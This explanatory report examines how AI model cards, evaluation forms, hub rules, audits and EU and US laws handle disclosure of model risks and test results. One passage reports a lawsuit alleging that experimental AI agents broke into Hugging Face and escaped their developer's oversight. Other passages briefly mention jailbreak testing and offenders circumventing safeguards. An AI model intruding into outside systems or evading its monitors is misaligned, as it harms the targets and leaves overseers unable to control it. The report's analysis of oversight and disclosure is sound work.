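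The developer of Qwen3-4B-Base advertised training in 119 languages without making clear which ones it had tested. Dhar and colleagues looked up the languages in the cited benchmarks and counted 63. They found no safety tests, which is partly understandable because a base model has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so testing whether it refuses requests would make little sense.

The form was most revealing for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In its announcement, Google described how a responsibility and safety committee had reviewed the model's risks, but gave no concrete findings. Such a description may reassure readers of an announcement, but the form's safety fields required results, so the whole section became "N.A".

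"N.A" here means that the information was not public, which leaves open whether the developer ran no test, kept the result private or thought the test irrelevant. A form could easily offer those as separate answers. Dhar and colleagues, who argue that "evaluation reporting is not a marketing exercise", also want each report to link to a procedure for challenging its claims and to name the team that must respond. They have not yet tested whether readers understand their form better than an ordinary card.

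The similarly named Evaluation Cards are a public tool that collects published results and shows readers what is missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, compared 15 earlier formats and tools, including two called Audit Cards and STREAM, which specify part of what a report should state but include no format for storing results. They argue that forms rarely catch on if people have to fill them in by hand, so their tool imports what it can from existing sources. For each result it addresses four questions:

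- Does the record include the settings needed to run the test again?
- How many of 28 documentation fields are filled in for the benchmark?
- Did the developer or someone else report the score?
- Did other reports use different settings or get a different score?

The tool also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500. Another score labelled "MATH" might come from different problems, in which case the two scores would not be comparable.

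The database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases it lacked at least one basic setting, usually the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The team also looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

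Outside checks are also rare, with only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs having results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had published scores on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for.

These figures describe only what reached the database. The tool imports many results from leaderboards and testing software, so it may lack a setting that a developer gave in a report's appendix. The 12 people Reuel and colleagues interviewed were generally positive about the tool, but its usability has not yet been tested systematically.

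### Where the model came from

A complete record of a test does not tell a deployer whose behaviour the model has inherited. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose for downloadable models addresses their complaint about hidden heritage. Its main fields cover:

- the base model and its exact version, and any merging or further training;
- other models that wrote training examples or judged answers, and which behaviours they influenced;
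- each stage of safety training, and whether the feedback came from people or from AI;
- how the model responds to direct harmful requests, rephrased requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks;
- the size of the test set, who or what judged the answers, and the date;
- known failures, and what nobody has tested.

The template addresses copied safety claims by limiting each safety card to one release and telling anyone who fine-tunes the model to update or replace the card. They may refer to the parent model's card but not copy it word for word. They should also repeat the safety tests after significant changes and do at least a spot check after any fine-tuning.

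Chae and colleagues rank origins above benchmark scores and make the benchmark section optional. This makes sense for someone investigating why a model behaves as it does. If a chatbot learned from another chatbot's answers, it may have picked up the same blind spots, and the card shows where to look for them. But the origins of the training examples don't show a deployer how often the model gives dangerous instructions, so the fields on observed behaviour matter more for that purpose.

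Some of those fields are also too easy to fill in. The template has boxes to tick for statements such as "Refuses explicit self-harm instructions", but no place beside them to record how often the model refuses. A developer could tick the box after five attempts, and the card would then contain another unsupported assurance in a more official-looking format. The part on harmful requests works better because developers are expected to describe the behaviour they observed, with a refusal rate of 95% given as an example.

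The template has nine parts, some with dozens of entries. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that too many fields can bury the important ones, and they tried to limit the detail. They have not reported how long the template takes to fill in or whether anyone understands a model better after reading a completed one.

### How many fields are enough?

Other researchers focus on giving every card the same structure. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different section names. They propose supplementing existing cards with a core of 20 to 30 fields, including the intended use, the exact names of the main benchmarks, the broad types of training data and the known areas of risk. Developers would publish the core in a format that software can read.

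Keeping a core short is difficult. The scorecard that Mamirov and colleagues built on this idea has 36 entries. Some of its weights are also debatable. Out of 100 points, a full description of the training data is worth 7, the model's architecture 4, out-of-scope uses 3, and red-teaming results (what testers found when they tried to make the model misbehave) only 1. A hospital choosing a model would probably gain more from the out-of-scope uses than from the architecture.

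*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) collects 217 possible fields from the documentation of 240 popular projects and sorts them into eight modules: model details, model use, data, training, performance and limitations, feedback, broader implications, and more information.

Developers are not expected to complete all 217 fields, so Yang and colleagues set a pass mark for each module. They weight each field by the share of the 240 projects that include it. A module's pass mark depends on how many fields it has and how often projects fill them in. In their example, the weights in a module add up to 2.4, and the module accounts for 18% of what projects document and 14% of all fields. The average of those shares is 16%, so the pass mark is 16% of 2.4, or 0.384. A project that completes three fields with weights of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05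 scores 0.26 and fails. If it completes two more, with weights of 0.08 and 0.06, its score rises to 0.40 and it passes.

This method builds current habits into the standard. Suppose that 120 of the 240 projects state an intended use and only 12 state any out-of-scope uses. The weights would be 0.50 and 0.05, so a card with an intended use would pass the module in the example even if it omitted where the model fails. Yang and colleagues say that their weights don't measure importance, but they still advise authors to fill in the fields with the highest weights first, which leaves the most neglected subjects until last.

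The pass marks are also low. If each of the two sets of shares adds up to 100% over the eight modules, as their definitions imply, the average pass mark is an eighth of a module's total weight. A card could therefore pass while omitting nearly everything a deployer needs.

### Do better forms change what people write and choose?

There is evidence on three of these formats, and in each case the people who designed the format also ran the study.

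Bhat and colleagues built DocML, which displays the sections of a model card beside the code while a data scientist develops a model. It explains each section, links to good examples and warns the author about empty sections before export. The researchers asked 16 people to choose and document a model and then to develop another, with about 20 minutes for each task. Half of them used DocML.

Three of the eight participants with DocML wrote something about ethics, such as a note that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs, while none of those without it did. This is weak evidence, because if DocML made no difference, there would still be a 10% chance that all three were in the DocML group. Also, because of a technical fault, one of the three could use the tool only at the end of the second task. But the researchers had told everyone about the model card proposal beforehand, which may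 have made the two groups more alike than they would be at work.

DocML did not make the documentation more accurate. The researchers planted three mismatches between the model card and the code. Participants with DocML corrected nine of a possible 24, and those without it corrected ten. A prompt may remind an author to cover a neglected subject, but the author still has to check the facts.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a report on a model that lists example uses, puts the most important risks first and suggests a remedy for each. The researchers asked 50 AI developers to write to a manager requesting approval to use a model in hiring, once using the risk section of an ordinary model card and once using the new report. Of the developers, 74% preferred the new report. On a five-point scale, the developers rated it 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, against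 3.40 for the ordinary card, but they did not rate it significantly more relevant to the task.

The second study more closely resembled a deployer's decision. In it, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two models for a task such as transcribing speech for subtitles. They first chose from the models' descriptions, then read either ordinary risk sections or the new reports and could change their choice. Everyone later repeated this with another pair of models and the other kind of report.

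Three of the paper's authors scored the participants' explanations of their choices by counting the risks and remedies mentioned and rating the reasoning. Developers and designers gave significantly better explanations with the new report, but the improvement among media professionals could have been due to chance. The higher counts were partly to be expected, because the new report lists more risks and remedies for people to mention. After reading the new report, 82% of developers changed their choice, compared with 76% after reading the ordinary sections. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about risks, but the new report did not lower their confidence significantly more than the ordinary card did.

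The study by Rao and colleagues suggests that a clearer account of risks makes some people reason more carefully. It can't show that they choose better, because the researchers deliberately paired models of similar quality, with no right answer. The participants were also choosing for an imaginary project, where a mistake would have no consequences for them.

Yang and colleagues tested their eight modules with 23 volunteers from industry and universities. The volunteers compared original documentation with a restructured version for three models. They preferred the new version for quick understanding in 58 of 62 judgements and for consulting later in 61 of 63. Everyone saw the versions in the same fixed order, and each person made several judgements, so the results are less conclusive than the totals suggest. No volunteer had to choose a model or answer a question about one. The new versions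 contained about 38% less prose, which may explain much of their appeal. An author could achieve some of that reduction by editing an ordinary card.

### When software finds a field empty

A database field may be empty because nobody supplied the information or because the software failed to collect it. Erfan and colleagues' study of AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a model's datasets, licence and documentation, illustrates both problems. The software that compiled the lists found no intended use for any of 97,940 models.

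It must have missed many of them. Roughly a fifth of the cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sampled in 2022 had a filled-in section on intended use, and at that rate some 20,000 of these models would have one.

The other results also point to the software. The software gave almost every model the same metadata score, 40%, because it nearly always found the same two of five fields. One of the missing fields was the model's domain, such as medicine or law, which it found for only four models. It is unlikely that the developers of nearly 98,000 models all left out the same fields.

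Authors are probably responsible for some of the other gaps, such as missing licences, because a licence is a labelled entry that a program can read without interpreting prose. The software's average score for the documentation fields was 19.5%, but nobody can tell how much of the rest was missing from the cards and how much the software overlooked. A study could settle this by comparing the software's output with what people find when they read a few hundred of the cards.

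In the meantime, displaying these scores on a hub would penalise authors who described their model's uses in ordinary sentences. It would be safer to ask authors directly for the few essential facts, as Hugging Face already does for licences.

### Cards that software writes

Software could also fill in the fields, and much of the text on risks is already reused from other cards. Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 model cards from July 2024 and found that only 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had the same wording as one of an initial set of 2,672 cards.

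Their system drafts a risk section for each model. It finds risks in the cards of similar models and in reports of real incidents, then uses a language model to adapt them to the model in question. An earlier system, CardGen, drafts missing sections from a model's research paper and code, but many models on Hugging Face have neither.

The researchers tested their system on some of the most downloaded models whose cards already had risk sections. When the system drew on ten similar cards, its drafts included about 75% of the risks in the original card, but only about one in five of the drafted risks matched a risk listed there. Gaps in the original cards explain part of the mismatch. The researchers read the drafts for the ten most downloaded models themselves and judged most of the risks relevant, including some that the original cards had left out.

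Even a relevant risk is only a guess about a particular model until somebody tests for it, so such drafts would work best as lists of things to test. If an author publishes a draft unchanged, they should at least state on the card that software suggested the risks and nobody has checked them.

Software is more dependable for facts it can record directly, such as the base model a training program loaded, the data files it read and the time it finished.

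### Proof that a test took place

Cryptography can reveal later changes to some of these records. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. A developer can publish the hashes of a model and a test set and sign the record with a secret key. Deployers can then confirm that they downloaded the same model and test set and that nobody has edited the record since the developer signed it.

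A signature alone doesn't show that the developer ran the test honestly. To address this, some researchers use attestation, in which protected hardware confirms which program ran on which files. Erfan and colleagues describe systems including AIBoMGen, which creates a signed bill of materials during training, and Laminator, which uses hardware to produce verifiable "property cards" for models.

In the HelpChat example, attestation could show that this version of the model produced these answers to these 400 requests. It could not show that the two employees judged the answers correctly, or that the company hadn't run nine other tests and left out the results. Similarly, a hash of the training data proves which file the developer used, but not whether the file contains stolen medical records. Attestation is therefore best suited to deployers who doubt a specific claim, but most model cards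 do not yet contain claims specific enough to attest.

### A short core and its cost

No study has compared fields to find out which ones improve deployers' decisions. The best guide is therefore the gaps that have already caused trouble, which suggest a core of seven fields:

1. The exact version of the model, its base model, and any other models whose answers it learned from.
2. Intended uses, and uses that the developer advises against, with reasons.
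3. The main test results, each with the test's version, the settings, the number of items and the tester.
4. The same results for the groups, languages or conditions in which the model did worst.
5. Safety results in the same form, with the number of failures.
6. Known failures, with an example of each.
7. What nobody has tested, including any changes since the last test.

A date would let readers judge whether the card is current, and a contact address would let them report mistakes. Architecture, energy use and detailed training settings matter to researchers and regulators, but they could go on a linked page.

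Testing would take most of the time. A Hugging Face employee needed about 40 minutes to write a detailed card from existing information. Reading 400 answers at a minute each takes nearly seven hours, and twice that if two people read every answer. With 100 requests, one person could finish in under two hours. Three failures would again give a rate of 3%, but the interval would widen to about 1.0–8.5%. The estimate would be much less precise, but still more informative than an assurance.

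Dhar and colleagues sensibly advise against requiring tests that developers can't afford to run. A hobbyist can name the base model and write "not tested since fine-tuning" within minutes, which would help a deployer more than a safety section copied from the base model's card. The bigger drawback may be that the model becomes less appealing, since an honest entry can look worse than a rival's blank one. The form therefore works best when every author has to answer the same questions.

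## Can laws, hub rules or outside checks make disclosure reliable?

By December 2026, the European Union (EU) and California required some developers to document their models, and laws in New York and Illinois were about to take effect. These laws mostly cover the largest models and the most serious risks. Developers of ordinary models on Hugging Face still have almost no legal duty to report where their models fail, so users depend on the hub's rules and on whether anyone else has tested the models.

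### What the EU requires, and who may read it

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, the rules have applied since 2 August 2025. They require developers to prepare three documents.

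| Document | Main contents | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Training process, test results, computing power, energy use | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Intended tasks, use policy, licence, architecture, type and origin of training data | Companies that intend to put the model into their own AI system |
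| Training summary | The content used for training, on an official template | Everyone |

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires developers to give other companies information that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. That is close to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted from a model card. But the minimum list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* includes no test results or known failures, and developers may protect their trade secrets. A newspaper comparing five models for its comment section can ask each developer for this information, but it has no right to the technical documentation, which contains the test results.

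Regulators can also demand figures that companies have stopped publishing. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists training compute and energy consumption among the required contents. AI21 Labs dropped both from its public reporting in 2025. The AI Act lets officials see such figures, but customers may never see them. Partnership on AI warned about this shift towards private disclosure.

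The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply, turns these duties into a Model Documentation Form. The form marks whether each item goes to the AI Office, to national authorities or to companies building on the model. Energy use goes only to the authorities, while intended uses also go to the companies. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing the information. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

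Free and open-source models are exempt from everything in the table except the training summary if the developer publishes the parameters and describes the architecture and how to use the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category that generally starts at 10²⁵ training operations. Openness is a poor substitute for the missing documents, because nobody can identify a model's weaknesses by reading its parameters.

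The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine developers for supplying misleading information in reply to a formal request. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the rules work.

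### Three US state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, passed a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of SB 53's wording. All three apply to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

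The table is based on the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
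| Time limit for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Every frontier developer has to publish a report when it releases a model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these seven items is a test result or a known weakness. For example, a developer has to list Polish as a supported language but doesn't have to reveal that the model makes twice as many mistakes in it.

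Large developers must add summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risk, what they found and how far outsiders were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without real human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Harm from a chatbot that gave thousands of patients bad advice, one at a time, would not qualify. Developers can put all of this information in a system card, so the laws support the recent emphasis on dangerous capabilities and do little to reverse the decline in reporting on bias.

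These laws should reduce the number of late model cards, because they require the report no later than the model's release. OpenAI could not have skipped the report for GPT-4.1 just by saying that the model was "not a frontier model", because the legal test is computing power. Google's explanation that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental might have been a better defense, because releasing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it.

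Outsiders can't easily tell which models the laws cover, since many companies no longer publish how much computing power they used. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update its law's definitions, and consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model falls under them.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU's 3% would be at least $15 million. SB 53 originally had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish the basic report, but none of the three laws sets a penalty for failing to do so.

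### Bans on misleading safety statements

All three laws forbid frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

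A company could therefore break these laws by exaggerating how reliably its model refuses to help with biological weapons. Inventing a bias score would not break them, although it could still break the general law on deception. Phrases such as "built responsibly" probably remain legal under both.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, where companies can legally say nothing. It applies less to release reports, because large developers must summarise their risk assessments there, and the good-faith exemption protects honest mistakes.

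California has also used laws older than SB 53 to challenge a safety assurance. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over an attack in which the company's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and then missed or ignored signs that the agents had escaped. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so SB 53 could still matter. If the state wins, companies will have reason to treat general safety assurances as claims they may have to prove.

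Congress could also override the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that, after a year of attempts, the federal government had produced an executive order and several proposals but no statute. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of these three laws. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants stricter state laws to survive.

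### One small model under each law

HelpChat, the invented chatbot from the previous section, shows how much these laws leave out. Suppose its maker started from an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens of customer conversations adds only 4.8 × 10¹⁷.

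The original model took more than 10²³ operations to train and counts as general-purpose in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies such a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. HelpChat's maker used less than a millionth, so it doesn't have to prepare any documents under Article 53. If the original model has a qualifying open-source licence, its developer doesn't have to give HelpChat's maker any information beyond the public training summary.

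HelpChat is far too small for the three US state laws to apply, since its total computing power is about 1/140 of the threshold. Starting from a much larger model would not change the outcome. A fine-tuned version of a frontier model is also a frontier model, because the threshold includes the original training. But California and New York count only the computing power a company used itself when defining a frontier developer, and Illinois's wording seems to have the same effect. A company could therefore weaken a frontier model's safeguards by fine-tuning it without owing anyone a new report.

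Another California law, AB 2013, does apply to HelpChat. According to the summary of existing law on CalMatters, developers of generative AI must post documentation about their training data before they offer a system, or a substantially modified one, to Californians. The law has no compute threshold, and fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how a system performs. HelpChat's maker would therefore have to describe the customer conversations, but would not have to disclose the 12 harmful answers in its safety test.

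The California legislature left out small developers to avoid burdening them, but noted that their models might need further legislation later. Chae and colleagues argue for baseline disclosure regardless of a model's popularity or developer, because each developer now decides what to reveal. A hub could introduce such a baseline much faster than a legislature could.

### What a hub could require

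Hugging Face's published rules are light, and model cards are optional. The company does restrict some models based on what they can do. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that platforms such as Hugging Face generally prohibit models that can generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but that enforcement varies. A hub that can't consistently enforce a ban on something so clearly illegal is unlikely to manage to check the prose of two million cards.

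A hub could more easily require answers to a few questions at upload. For each kind of test, the author would choose between "tested, with this result", "tested, result withheld" and "not tested". A hobbyist could answer in a minute. A developer that wanted to hide a bad bias score would have to admit withholding it or lie, and regulators can punish a lie more easily than an omission.

The hub could reserve its longer requirements for models that people use. Erfan and colleagues found about 98,000 models with more than 100 downloads, roughly 4% of all models on Hugging Face at the end of 2025. At 40 minutes per card, documenting them would take about 65,000 hours, compared with 1.5 million for the whole hub. The hub would still have to ask the short questions at upload, because a rule based only on downloads would take effect after the first deployers had chosen a model.

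Search ranking would be a gentler tool. Hugging Face already moves models up its Trending list for visits and likes, and it could do the same for documentation. But a ranking that counted filled fields would reward authors for having a language model fill them in. It would be better to reward things that a program can check, such as a working link to the test data or a matching result from another user. An author should also get the same credit for a bad score as for a good one, and "not tested" should count as an answer. Otherwise authors would have a new reason to make up answers. No published study seems to have tried either kind of ranking.

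Labelling scores would be the easiest measure to introduce. Hugging Face's metadata format has an optional field that marks a score as verified by Hugging Face. The hub could print "reported by the developer" next to every other score, which would be accurate and wouldn't require anyone to judge whether the score was right. Labelling vague prose would be much harder, because a moderator would have to decide whether a phrase like "robust safeguards" makes a factual claim.

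Licences are a weaker way to pass warnings on to later users. Chae and colleagues point out that permissive licences conflict with any separate list of prohibited uses. US courts have also been sceptical that terms bind people who could find them only by following a link. A hub can avoid this legal problem by displaying the parent model's warnings on the page of every fine-tuned version, since the metadata often names the parent.

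Any of these measures might lead some authors to switch to a competing site with fewer disclosure requirements. The risk is probably small for a one-minute form and larger for a measure that lowers popular models in the rankings.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Even full public disclosure would leave out information that companies have good reason to keep secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes audits in which independent experts see confidential material, check a company's safety claims against it and publish their conclusions. The paper compares this to accountants checking a company's financial statements. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal but also know its difficulties first-hand.

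One proposal for AI audits defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, in which assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which the proposal recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, assessors see more and rely less on the company's word. The two upper levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, so no audit available today can do that.

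Two companies have moved beyond occasional reviews. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

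Removing the veto is an improvement, since METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was still subject to one. But redaction can do almost as much damage, as when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of its AI research. A delayed report can also arrive after deployers have chosen a model. Assessors can limit the harm from redaction by stating whether the missing material would make a reader more or less worried, as METR did in October.

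The comparison with banks is only partly right. Bank examiners work for public authorities and don't need the bank's consent, whereas the assessors have access because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it. Brundage and colleagues observed before these announcements that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of such work.

Illinois will remove some of that discretion. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the yearly audit as the main difference from the laws in California and New York. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the law that includes the ban on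 misleading statements. It should therefore cover whether the company's public claims about catastrophic risk were accurate, but it does not have to establish that a model is safe.

These arrangements have little to do with most deployers, because they involve a handful of companies and mainly concern catastrophic risks. A much simpler outside check would help the maker of HelpChat. Another person could run the same 400 requests and post the result, but such repeat tests are still rare.

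### What happened with drug advertising

The United States has required warnings in promotional material for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires prescription drug advertisements to present a "fair balance" between benefits and risks, so a company can't put the benefits in large type and hide the side effects. Under such a rule, a developer that advertised a model's 98% refusal rate in English would have to print its 71% rate in Polish just as clearly.

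*Content Analysis of False and Misleading Claims in Television Advertising for Prescription and Nonprescription Drugs* (Faerber and Kreling, 2014) checked the most prominent claims in US television drug advertisements. It rated 43% of the claims for prescription drugs as objectively true, compared with 23% for non-prescription drugs, which don't have to meet the fair balance rule. Most of the other claims were potentially misleading rather than false, for instance because they left out important information. The rule may have helped, although the two kinds of drug differ in other ways, and more than half of the prescription drug claims were still not rated objectively true.

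Weak enforcement may be one reason. *A Decade of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs* (Donohue, Cevasco and Rosenthal, 2007) reports that the FDA sent companies 142 letters about advertising violations in 1997 and 21 in 2006, while spending on advertising to consumers rose several times over. Better compliance could explain some of the fall, but the paper also points to a staff shortage and a new legal review that delayed the letters.

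The format of the warnings matters too. In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch gave people advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of them clearly more effective. Some people got the ads with the usual page of small print, while others got them with a short table showing how often patients improved or had side effects with and without the drug. When asked which drug they would take, 68% of those with the table chose the better one, compared with 31% of those with the small print.

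Both groups had risk information, so the material given to either would have met a legal duty to mention risks. The result supports requiring a few numbers in a fixed layout rather than a section on risks. The effect might be smaller for chatbots, because a chatbot with thousands of uses is harder to summarise than a heartburn drug.

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Such rules are most likely to fail because developers respond with boilerplate. The US state laws require developers to state intended uses, and a developer can comply by writing "a general-purpose assistant". Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to compare but no more specific. A rule that requires developers to report the number of trials and failures leaves less room for empty wording, and anyone who repeats the test can catch a false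 answer.

Trade secrets are a good reason to keep some details private, and the state laws handle them fairly sensibly. A developer may redact a document to protect its secrets, but it must keep the original for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The developer still decides first what is secret, so someone independent needs to see the originals, as Illinois's auditors will. Failure rates seldom deserve this protection, because any competitor can measure them by using the product.

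The concern that disclosure could help offenders is more serious than it sounds in general discussions of transparency. Kale and colleagues describe how people who make abuse images work together to get around safeguards, while developers usually disclose only high-level descriptions of their defences. Publishing how often a filter fails is less risky than publishing the prompts that defeat it, though even a failure rate could steer offenders towards the weakest model.

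In this area, developers may also be unable to supply a compulsory test result lawfully. It is illegal in the United States to generate such images deliberately, even to test a model, so developers either test a stand-in or don't test at all. If a form demanded a failure rate for every kind of harm, they would leave this one blank or enter a misleading zero. Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions carry out limited, secure tests. Until that happens, the most informative entry would name the stand-in, give the result, and state plainly that nobody has tested whether the model produces the illegal images themselves.
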